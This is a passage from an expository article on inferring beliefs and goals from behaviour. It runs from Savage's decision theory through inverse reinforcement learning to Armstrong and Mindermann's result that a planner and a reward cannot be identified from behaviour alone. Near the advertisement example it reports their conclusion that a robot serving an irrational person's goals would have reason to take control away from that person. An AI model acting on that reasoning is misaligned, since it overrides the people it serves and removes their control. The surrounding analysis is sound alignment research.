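| Tea if there is no meeting, otherwise nothing | ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 | ¾ × ⅔ × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Coffee if there is a meeting, otherwise tea | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Tea in either case | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

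The two accounts give every option the same expected utility, because ¼ × 2u and ¾ × ⅔u both equal ½u. They therefore imply the same preferences, which satisfy Savage's axioms if we extend the example to enough states. Savage's requirement that she rank outcomes in the same order in every state doesn't help us choose between the accounts. On both, she ranks coffee above tea and tea above nothing, with or without a meeting, and only the size of the gaps in utility differs.

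The same trick works for any credences that give each state more than zero. If p(s) is her credence in state s according to Savage, and q(s) is any other such credence, we can set her utility for outcome x in state s to

p(s) × u(x) / q(s).

When we multiply by q(s) to calculate the expected utility, q(s) cancels out. Without an assumption about how an agent's utilities vary from state to state, we can infer almost nothing from her choices about which events she considers likely.

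Savage's assumption that outcomes are worth the same in every state is not enough to identify an agent's beliefs, because observers can apply it to different descriptions of what she gets. Suppose a canteen voucher buys three cups of coffee if there is a meeting and one if there isn't, and she values every cup equally. She is indifferent between getting a voucher only if there is a meeting and getting one only if there isn't. An observer who thinks that vouchers have a constant value will infer that her credence in a meeting is ½. Another who thinks that cups have a constant value will infer ¼, because ¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1.

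The two accounts in the table predict different choices if her beliefs change. Suppose a colleague whom she trusts tells her that the chance of a meeting is exactly ½. If the first account is right, she is still indifferent between getting coffee only if there is a meeting and getting it only if there isn't. If the second is right, the first option is now worth ½ × 2 = 1 to her and the other ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, so she will choose the first option. This test can separate the accounts, but the observer has to assume that she believes her colleague. To use her choices as evidence of what she wants, he needs evidence of what she believes that doesn't come from the same choices.

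### Credences that are not probabilities

Even if an agent's utilities are the same in every state, her preferences don't fully determine her beliefs. Lyle Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that the preferences described in representation theorems also fit agents whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. We can exclude these agents only by assuming expected utility theory from the start.

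For example, an observer could square all of the woman's credences. The two possibilities for tomorrow's meeting would then have a credence of ¼ each, which adds up to ½ instead of 1. If the observer also assumes that her planner weights each utility by the square root of her credence, she will choose as before, because the two changes cancel out. Her utilities stay the same in this example, but once the observer allows for planners with real biases, a change in her goals can also be offset by changes elsewhere in the model.

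The draft paper *realism and representations in decision theory* discusses whether representations like these two describe different psychologies or are different notations for the same one. The squared credences seem to be a change of notation, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. It would make sense to ask which state of mind the woman really has only if there were some further difference in how she thinks or reacts.

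According to Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Zynda holds that only the features shared by all the representations are real. On this view, it can be a fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then no longer say that one person is more confident of something than another, or explain why close comparisons take longer. People need hardly any time to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would have to think harder about whether to stake it on Bush or on Dick Cheney being one.

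Zynda's view also has a problem if we count representations whose utilities depend on the state. In one representation the woman finds the meeting as likely as not, and in the other she finds it unlikely, so the representations differ even in how they order her credences. Yet they can't just be different notations for the same state of mind if her reaction to her colleague's news would differ depending on which was correct.

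### Why a theorem doesn't define belief and desire

Some philosophers have hoped to use representation theorems to explain what credences and utilities are. On this view, to have a credence of 0.3 is to have preferences to which the theorem assigns that number. The observer's problem would then largely disappear, because there would be no fact beyond those preferences for him to get wrong.

Meacham and Weisberg reject the view that an agent's credences and utilities are whatever a representation theorem derives from its preferences. In their example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but still prefers the course of action that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem yields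 his old credences and utilities instead of the ones he now has. They also note that we could represent a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk, even though it isn't one.

A defender of the theorem may reasonably reply that such a Holmes is impossible, since nobody could want something, know how to get it, and have no tendency to pursue it. But Meacham and Weisberg point out that this reply adds an assumption about how minds work that is not part of the theorem, and they ask where it comes from.

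If the assumption that people maximise utility is empirical, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Kahneman and Tversky's experiments found that people consistently violate Savage's sure-thing principle, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals that suggest people often violate transitivity too. One can always say that the shopper loves a bargain and that her utility function includes this. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility includes every impulse and bias, it is just whatever is left of preference once we have taken out belief, and it is trivial that people maximise it.

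A more cautious version is that the theorem's numbers are approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg think that other theories of choice under risk, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, are better approximations, though they acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility. An even more cautious version is only about what people's credences and utilities would be if they satisfied the axioms. Nobody has met such people, so there is no evidence for this version. Their utilities might well vary with the state, as the woman's do on the second account in the table.

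If the assumption isn't empirical, it is a definition of credences and utilities. We may define the words this way, but then anyone who violates the axioms has no credences or utilities in the new sense, and that seems to include almost everyone. The advice to maximise expected utility would also become pointless, because it would apply only to people who already follow it.

The philosopher David Christensen tried to defend part of this programme by replacing the definition with the rule that you ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on whichever of two events you are more confident will happen. This avoids any claim about what people are actually like. Christensen wanted to show that rational credences must be probabilities, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that his rule doesn't require this. Squaring someone's credences leaves their order unchanged, so the squared numbers satisfy the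 rule just as well.

Bradley's reading of Ramsey is a better defence, because it needs the theorem only to measure beliefs and desires, not to define them. We can use the theorem to measure what someone believes and wants if we have independent reasons to think that she roughly maximises expected utility in a certain kind of decision, and that her utilities don't depend on the state. The evidence against expected utility still matters, but as a reason to measure with a better theory of choice. The observer must then know which theory applies to the agent, and he can't learn that from the theorem.

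Meacham and Weisberg would start from our everyday notions of confidence and desire and leave psychologists to improve them. This lets us use many kinds of evidence about beliefs, such as what someone has seen or said. Philosophers including Donald Davidson and David Lewis have proposed principles for weighing this evidence, such as the principle that an agent mostly believes what someone in her position would have reason to believe.

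### Predicting an agent in a new setting

An observer may be able to predict what an agent will do without knowing exactly what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied how far this is possible, with AI systems in mind. They assume that the agent acts on a world model, an internal picture of how its actions lead to results. Several world models may fit the agent's observed behaviour, so Bellot and colleagues derive bounds on how it could behave in environments where nobody has observed it. They regard these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

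The two doors illustrate such a bound. Suppose the observer knows that coffee is worth 1 to the woman, tea 0.8 and no drink 0, and that she maximises expected utility. When she chooses the right door on Tuesday, he learns that her credence in finding coffee behind the left one is at most 0.8. On Wednesday her beliefs are the same, but there is a different drink behind the right door, and she knows what it is. If the drink is worth 0.9 to her, he can be sure she will go right. If it is worth 0.5, he can't tell, because she will go right if her credence in coffee is 0.3 and left if it is 0.6.

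More observations would narrow the range. If she had gone left on an earlier day, with the same beliefs about the coffee, when the drink on the right was worth 0.6, her credence would have to be between 0.6 and 0.8. The observer could then predict that she would go left when the drink on the right is worth 0.5. He would be unsure only when it is worth between 0.6 and 0.8.

These predictions depend on his knowing her utilities. If he knows only how she ranks the drinks, he can still predict from Tuesday's choice that she will go right for anything she likes better than tea. He can't predict her choice for a drink she likes less than tea but more than no drink. He also has to assume that her beliefs about the left door haven't changed, which is harder to justify in a new setting, where she may have learned something he doesn't know.

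## Inferring a reward function from the actions of an assumed optimiser

Research on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) began by assuming that the agent and the observer both know exactly what the agent's actions can lead to, and that the agent always does what is best for it in the long run. These assumptions fix the agent's beliefs and planner, so any remaining uncertainty is about its goal.

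*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. The observer knows the agent's possible states and actions, and the transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action in one state leads to another. The observer also knows the agent's policy, assumes that it is optimal, and has to find the rewards. Ng and Russell thought that this could help machines learn skills from an expert and reveal what a natural system is optimising.

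An agent that plans ahead has to weigh rewards now against rewards later. Researchers usually model this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and V the list of values. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy. This equals the reward of the state itself plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the matrix P contains the transition probabilities under the policy, then

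V = R + γPV, and so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix.

A policy is optimal if the agent can never gain by departing from it for a single step. The agent gets the reward of its current state whatever it does there, so an action matters only through the state it leads to. Let Pₐ contain the transition probabilities of action a. Then PV must be at least as large as PₐV in every state, which gives Ng and Russell's condition:

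(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The observer knows everything here except R. The condition is a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly, just as it can solve Afriat's inequalities for purchases.

### Two rooms

An office has a tea room, A, and a coffee room, B. Each hour the woman can stay where she is or switch rooms. She moves from A to B and then stays in B. Let r(A) and r(B) be her rewards for an hour in each room.

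Staying in B for good is worth V(B) = r(B)/(1 − γ). Starting in A is worth V(A) = r(A) + γV(B), because she spends one hour there and then moves. The difference is

V(B) − V(A) = (1 − γ)V(B) − r(A) = r(B) − r(A).

In either room, her policy takes her to B and the alternative takes her to A, so her policy is optimal exactly when r(B) ≥ r(A). Rewards of 0 for tea and 1 for coffee fit, and so do 0 and 1,000, or −5 and −3. The observer learns how she ranks the rooms but not how strongly she prefers one to the other. He doesn't learn how patient she is either, because the condition doesn't depend on γ.

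A reward of zero for both rooms also fits her behaviour, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), no series of experiments can exclude this explanation. The observer has to assume that she wants something, much as economists assume that a consumer always wants a little more.

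### Ng and Russell's extra criteria

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell suggested picking those that most clearly separate the observed policy from the alternatives. For each state, the observer calculates how much the agent would lose by taking the next best action instead of the observed one, and looks for rewards that maximise the sum of these losses. The observer also sets limits on the rewards and subtracts a penalty for their size, which favours rewards in which only a few states matter.

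In the two rooms, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty has weight w, he maximises

2(r(B) − r(A)) − w(|r(A)| + |r(B)|).

If w is below 2, the answer is 1 for coffee and −1 for tea, so she loves coffee and hates tea. If w is above 2, the answer is 0 for both, so she doesn't care. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, and the observer chose w. Ng and Russell presented these criteria as heuristics, and they are a reasonable way to get one usable answer, but they are not evidence about how much she likes coffee.

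### Changes to the rewards that never show

As with cardinal utilities, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to each leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The constant would matter if the agent could end the process, because a positive constant would reward it for continuing.

A less obvious change is **potential shaping**, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, analysed. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent goes from s to s′, add

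γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and so do the later terms. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) are left, and the latter shrinks to zero as T grows. So whatever the agent does, and whatever happens by chance, its total changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it starts. The change is the same for all policies, so the best policy is still the best. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

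Suppose γ is 0.9 and the woman gets 1 for each hour in the coffee room and 0 for each hour in the tea room. With a potential of 10 for the coffee room and 0 for the tea room, her rewards become:

- 9 for moving from tea to coffee,
- −9 for moving from coffee to tea,
- 0 for staying in either room.

Under the original rewards she enjoys every hour with coffee, while under the new ones she enjoys arriving but gets nothing from being there. These seem to be quite different goals, but they lead to the same choices, and her plan starting from the tea room is worth 9 under both.

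Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the rewards other than scaling or potential shaping will alter the optimal policy in some environment. But in a single environment, many other changes can leave the optimal policy unchanged. For example, if a third room has juice and she can always go straight to the coffee, raising the reward for juice from 0.2 to 0.8 doesn't change what she does.

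*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes another change of this kind. Suppose a machine dispenses coffee or tea with equal probability. An observer can't tell whether the drinks are worth 1 and 0.6 to the person using it or 0.8 each, because pressing the button is worth 0.8 on average either way. If someone repairs the machine so that it dispenses only coffee, the two accounts lead to different predictions. Rewards for steps that are impossible in the current environment can have any value without affecting behaviour.

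### Learning from mistakes

People don't always choose the best action, and exact optimality has an awkward consequence for an observer who insists on it: one wrong turn can rule out every reward function except a trivial one. Many IRL methods therefore assume a noisy planner. A **Boltzmann-rational** agent takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × the action's advantage),

where the advantage is how much better or worse the action is than the best one, and β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. Small mistakes are common and expensive ones are rare.

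This assumption lets the observer calculate how strong the woman's preferences are, which he could not do without it. Suppose that, in either room, she ends up with coffee in the next hour 90% of the time. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the odds of 9 to 1 imply that 0.9 × (r(B) − r(A)) = ln 9, so the difference in reward is about 2.44. If she ended up with coffee 99% of the time, the difference would be about 5.11.

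But these strengths depend on the assumption about mistakes. The planner at the two doors had a slip rate of 0.1 regardless of the stakes. If her planner works the same way, choosing coffee 90% of the time fits any reward function that gives coffee a higher reward than tea. Even with a Boltzmann-rational planner, the observer must know β, because doubling β and halving all the rewards leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

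The noise can also be evidence against a hypothesis about the goal. If rewards depend only on the room, a Boltzmann-rational agent must be as likely to move from A to B as to stay in B. A woman who moves to the coffee 90% of the time but stays there only 70% of the time can't be a Boltzmann-rational agent with rewards of this form.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, introduced **maximum-entropy IRL**, which applies a similar idea to whole paths. When actions have deterministic results, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(its total reward), so a path worth 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as one worth 1. The observer lists some features, such as hours with coffee and trips through the corridor, and looks for weights under which the model matches the average amount of each feature in the agent's behaviour. Among all the models that match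 these averages, the observer chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that assumes as little as possible beyond them. The method therefore requires the goal to be a weighted sum of the listed features. If the agent cares about the view from the window and the observer left it out, the observer will attribute its value to whichever listed features happen to occur with it.

Later versions specify more carefully what the agent knows when it acts. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably and takes its own future randomness into account, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent compares actions as if it would make no mistakes afterwards. Both models give a difference of 2.44 in the two rooms, but in general their results differ.

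**Bayesian IRL**, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, combines a noisy planner with a prior, which is the probability the observer gives each reward function before seeing any behaviour. He then multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability it gives to the actions he saw. If two functions give different probabilities to what she does, enough data will usually outweigh the prior. But enjoying each hour of coffee and enjoying only the arrival give every action the same probability, so only the prior determines how likely he thinks one is relative to the other. If he starts out thinking the first is four times as likely, he will still think so after watching her for ten years.

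*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) observes that methods with different assumptions about the agent target different reward functions, even when they start from the same policy. If two methods rely on the same planner, their agreement is therefore weaker support for the reward function they infer than it might seem.

### One policy, four reward functions

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom is left when the planner is of the maximum-causal-entropy kind and the observer knows the complete policy π. He can choose any numbers v(s) he likes as the values of the states. Exactly one reward function then produces both the policy and those values. In units where the noise has size 1, it is

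r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected value of v in the next state).

A policy contains too few numbers to determine the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n of the rewards free.

Researchers get a single answer by adding a normalisation, a condition that only one of the reward functions satisfies. The table shows the results of four normalisations for the woman who ends up with coffee 90% of the time, with γ = 0.9. The last column gives the probability that she would go to the coffee if γ fell to 0.5 and her rewards stayed the same.

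| Normalisation | Tea room: stay | Tea room: switch | Coffee room: stay | Coffee room: switch | Goes to coffee at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states have value 0 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 90% |
| Staying has reward 0 | 0 | 21.97 | 0 | −21.97 | Almost 100% |
| Switching has reward 0 | −1.16 | 0 | 1.16 | 0 | 85% |
| Only the room matters, and tea has reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 77% |

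If all states have value 0, the rewards are the logarithms of her action probabilities. This is the noisy counterpart of the function that gives 1 to whatever an agent does. We can construct such rewards for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so we learn nothing about her from finding that a noisy optimiser fits her behaviour in one environment. Cao and colleagues add that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat the agent as myopic, acting only for immediate reward.

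The entry of 21.97 and the zeros next to it all follow from the observer's decision to count staying as zero, so none of them is a discovery about her. Economists often make similar decisions, such as setting the payoff of doing nothing to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the practice to any condition that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. The paper proves that such a condition leaves only one possible reward function, but this is the agent's actual reward function only if the condition is true of the agent. Sometimes there is evidence that it is. In medicine, for example, past records may show how patients fared on average, and the observer can use them to set the average reward instead of picking a convenient number.

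The same paper shows that all the compatible reward functions give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. If she starts in the tea room, going to the coffee and staying there beats staying with the tea by 21.97 on every row of the table. An observer can therefore use any row to work out whether she would be better off under a different policy in these two rooms, but he needs the right row to predict what she would do elsewhere.

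### Watching the agent in other environments

The last column suggests a way to find it. If she goes to the coffee 77% of the time when γ is 0.5, only the last row fits her behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, are enough to identify the rewards up to an added constant, as long as the two environments differ in the right way. The scale of the rewards is also determined, because they assume that the observer knows the size of the noise.

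The environments also have to differ enough. If γ fell only from 0.9 to 0.89, the prediction in the last row would be 89.8% instead of 90%, and the observer would need a very long record to notice the difference. Cao and colleagues warn that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policy can produce large errors in the rewards.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. In the last hour before the office closes, the woman's choice reflects only her immediate reward and the final state's value, which the observer knows. Her earlier choices also reflect what she expects to come later. By comparing her earlier and final choices, the observer can sometimes separate present from future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this works only if her rewards don't change with time and her actions are varied enough to spread her time over the states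 in many different proportions. It fails if she has to alternate between two groups of states, because the observer could then add any number c to the rewards in one group and subtract c/γ from those in the other without any effect on her behaviour.

Amin and Singh let the experimenter redesign the environment, which reveals how strong an agent's preferences are even if it makes no mistakes. They assume that rewards depend only on the state. The experimenter first pairs up the rooms and lets the agent stay or switch within each pair, as in the two-room case. Each round of pairing eliminates half the candidates for the best room. The experimenter finds the worst room in the same way, then measures the other rooms with gambles, much as Ramsey measured utilities. In each of these rooms, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst room, and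 the experimenter adjusts the odds after each choice.

With 64 rooms, this takes six experiments to find the best room, six to find the worst, and ten rounds of gambles to place every other room's reward to within a thousandth of the gap between the best and the worst. The experiments and gambles leave only the scale, the added constant and whether the agent cares about anything undetermined. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational. They set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, and acknowledge that this is a choice of units.

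Real experimenters can't usually send an agent from any room to any other, so Amin and Singh also consider mazes in which the experimenter can only build walls. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also like a square y and pass through it when this adds no steps. After the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y. The experimenter now knows that y is rewarding too, and roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

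The observer still has to assume that the agent's tastes are stable and that it knows what its actions now lead to. For example, a mouse in a maze whose walls moved overnight will take some wrong turns, and an observer who thinks the mouse knows the new layout may conclude that it prefers dead ends. If the observer instead compares two people who differ in patience, he must assume that they like the same things.

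Amin and Singh let the reward depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues let it depend on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on where the action leads, potential shaping preserves the optimal policy under all transition probabilities, so rearranging the rooms will not show whether the woman likes having coffee or arriving at it. To distinguish the two, the observer would have to change the discount factor or assume beforehand that she does not value arriving, which is an assumption about her goals.

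### Working with all the rewards that fit

An observer may be able to answer his question even if many reward functions still fit the data. Skalse and colleagues count the data as good enough for a question if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer to that question. They also show that calculating something else from a policy can't remove ambiguity about the reward function, because two reward functions that lead to the same policy also lead to the same result for any calculation based on it.

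Researchers have therefore begun to report the **feasible set**, which contains all the compatible reward functions, instead of choosing one. The set depends on the assumed planner. If the agent is assumed to be a perfect optimiser, the set contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. Allowing the agent to fall short of the optimum by up to some amount makes the set larger. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli show that estimating the set becomes impractical when there are very many states, even if the rewards and transitions have a simple linear structure. They propose giving each reward function a degree of compatibility, based on how far the agent's policy falls short of the highest total reward possible under that function.

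Suppose the woman is in the office for three hours and spends the first with tea and the other two with coffee. If an hour with tea is worth 1 and an hour with coffee 0.9, her total is 2.8 and the best possible is 3, so she falls short by 0.2. If tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, she falls short by 2. Neither function is in the feasible set for a perfect optimiser, but the first is much nearer to explaining what she did. But the size of the shortfall depends on the scale of the rewards. With tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0, she falls short by only 0.02, although this function also makes coffee worthless. A reward of zero everywhere is still perfectly compatible with her behaviour.

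Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward function from the set and treating it as the agent's true one, because the result may be badly wrong and the observer gets no warning. They propose that the observer instead choose whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions in the set.

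For example, he may want to estimate how much more she values an hour with coffee than an hour with tea. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, her move to the coffee room shows that the difference is between 0 and 1. His safest estimate is 0.5, which can be wrong by at most 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli use this worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task, and here the data are poor. But if he had allowed rewards of up to 10, his safest estimate would have been 5, so the range he chose beforehand still determines the answer.

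This approach needs no prior, but it prepares for the worst case, so an observer with good reason to think that extreme tastes are rare would have to ignore that reason. Lazzati and Metelli also find that when the task is to name a reward function, the safest choice can lie outside the feasible set. That choice may be a good hedge, but under the observer's own assumptions it can't be what the agent wants.

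## Inferring a goal when the agent's rationality is also unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the planner is known. But people systematically put off work, forget things and overestimate their chances, and a model of random errors doesn't capture these patterns. To account for them, an observer has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the same behaviour.

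Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't support this inference. They write the link between the planner p, the reward function R and the policy π as

p(R) = π.

A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if they satisfy this equation. The observer must find the right compatible pair.

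### Any goal fits any behaviour

For any policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. An observer who excludes p as absurd because it ignores its goals is making an assumption about how goals affect behaviour. The observer can't have learned this from the policy, because p reproduces it perfectly.

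The problem remains if the observer considers other planners too. The woman can stay in or leave each room (tea in A, coffee in B), so she has four possible policies. Suppose her goal is either coffee or tea. A planner assigns one policy to each goal, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 planners. She goes to the coffee and stays there. Four planners produce this policy if her goal is coffee, and four produce it if her goal is tea, so an observer who thinks all 16 equally likely learns nothing about which drink she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of her behaviour given a goal isn't defined until the observer has decided how likely each planner is.

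Watching the agent for longer doesn't help. An observer who knows the agent's planner can often narrow down its rewards by changing the environment. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, so he can predict everything it will do. They compare the result to David Hume's claim that what ought to be can't be derived from what is.

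Someone who wants to help can do badly if he doesn't know the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the policy's shortfall at least half of the largest shortfall possible. Suppose a helper has to bring the woman coffee or tea, and each drink is worth something between −1 and 1 to her. If he brings coffee, he may fall short by 2, because coffee may be worth −1 and tea 1. If he tosses a coin, he falls short by 1 on average in the worst case, which is the best he can guarantee. The worst-case method of Lazzati and Metelli has the same limit, because without an assumption about the planner, every reward function fits the behaviour.

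### Five accounts of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward function, which fit any policy π but give no information about the agent. The first pairs an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward function, with a reward of zero for everything. The second pairs a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both signs, so the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and doing what π does earns −1.

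The same reversal works for any pair. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

So if (p, R) is compatible with the policy, (−p, −R) is too. Every explanation of what an agent wants has a counterpart in which the agent wants the opposite and is as bad at achieving that as it was good at achieving the original goal.

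The table applies this to the woman who moves from A to B and stays there.

| Planner | Reward function | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever brings the most reward in the long run | 1 for each hour with coffee, 0 with tea | Make sure she has coffee |
| Goes to the coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing makes any difference |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going to the coffee room or staying there, 0 for anything else | Let her do exactly what she is doing |
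| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going to the coffee room or staying there, 0 for anything else | Get her to do anything else |
| Takes whatever brings the least reward in the long run | −1 for each hour with coffee, 0 with tea | Keep her away from coffee |

All five accounts make the same predictions about her, but they have different implications for what would be good for her. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever show which theory is right, but we don't need to know, because either will do for making predictions. Someone who wants to give the woman what she wants, however, needs to know which account is right.

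How we explain an agent's behaviour also matters when someone interferes with the agent. Suppose an advertisement gets a man to buy something he would otherwise have ignored. We can say that the advertisement changed what he wants, or that he wants the same things as before and it disrupted his planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this difference using pairs of planners and rewards. They conclude from it that a robot that did whatever best served an irrational person's goals would have a reason to take control away from that person.

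### Adding a preference for simple explanations

Scientists usually prefer simpler theories when many fit their data, so an observer might hope to exclude the strange pairs by looking for the simplest account of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Write K for this length. Anyone who has a program for a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes a short extra instruction of, say, a bits. Anyone who has a program for the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with another short instruction of b bits. So for every compatible pair (p, R),

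K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

This also holds for the simplest compatible pair. If that pair takes a million bits and the two instructions take 200 bits together, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is within a few bits of the original, since it adds only two minus signs.

The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true account of the woman and all the other accounts take millions of symbols. The length of an account differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which instructions like these are short. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, though how short the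 instructions must be is a matter of judgement.

They also considered measures that count a program's running time. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it has to check the policy once for every possible action, but it can avoid this if it is allowed to read the program that computes the rewards. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has one extremely simple part. If the two parts have to be about equally complex, a degenerate pair can still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in half of the situations and the greedy one in the other half.

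They proved that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any account of the policy can be. They only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex, and they give informal arguments for this. First, a realistic account has to say how strong each bias is and when it appears. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so a particular account contains information about whoever is judging. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to goals and haven't found one.

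### Could the true account be the simplest?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that the true pair could still be the shortest way of producing the policy. If it is, the shortest program for the policy already contains the true planner and reward function, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they have to be built from that program. A search for the simplest pair would then find the true one first. He thinks the informal arguments miss this possibility. A pair can be complex even when nothing simpler produces the same behaviour, and it can contain more information than the policy without needing a longer program.

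Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events using initial conditions and laws. Someone could instead propose that there was nothing at the start and that the only law is that exactly these events happen. This proposal is hardly more complex than the shortest description of the events, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

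Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy. He agreed that simplicity helps with that, but said that dividing the policy into a planner and a reward function is a further step. He also developed the argument about biases. The true pair lets us calculate how far the agent falls short of its goal in every situation, so a program for the pair must be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and this record of shortfalls. Unless there is a simple way to derive the record from the policy alone, the true pair is more complex than the policy. Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question, because if he is right, the shortest program for the policy already contains what we need to calculate the shortfalls. Armstrong said that this claim needs support, and that nobody has found a simple derivation.

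Kokotajlo's objection succeeds against the conjecture that the true account must be more complex, but it is weaker against the reversed account. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so if reversing the signs takes ten bits, the reversed account starts out 1,024 times less probable than the original. But this advantage depends on how we write the program. We could write the planner to look for the lowest total from the start and list coffee as −1 in the reward function, and the program would need hardly any more symbols than the original. It would be strange if whether someone loves or hates coffee depended on that choice.

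Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity isn't enough. He expects that a better theory of the brain will explain behaviour in terms of many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward, and that people will then argue about which of these count as the person's goals.

Asking the woman whether she likes coffee doesn't rule out the account on which she hates it, because her answer is another action and her policy already includes it. If she hates coffee and her planner always does what is worst for her, it might also make her tell people to bring her coffee. In response to the suggestion that we ask people what they want, Armstrong said that we need some assumption about when they tell the truth before we can use what they say as evidence.

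### Modelling particular biases

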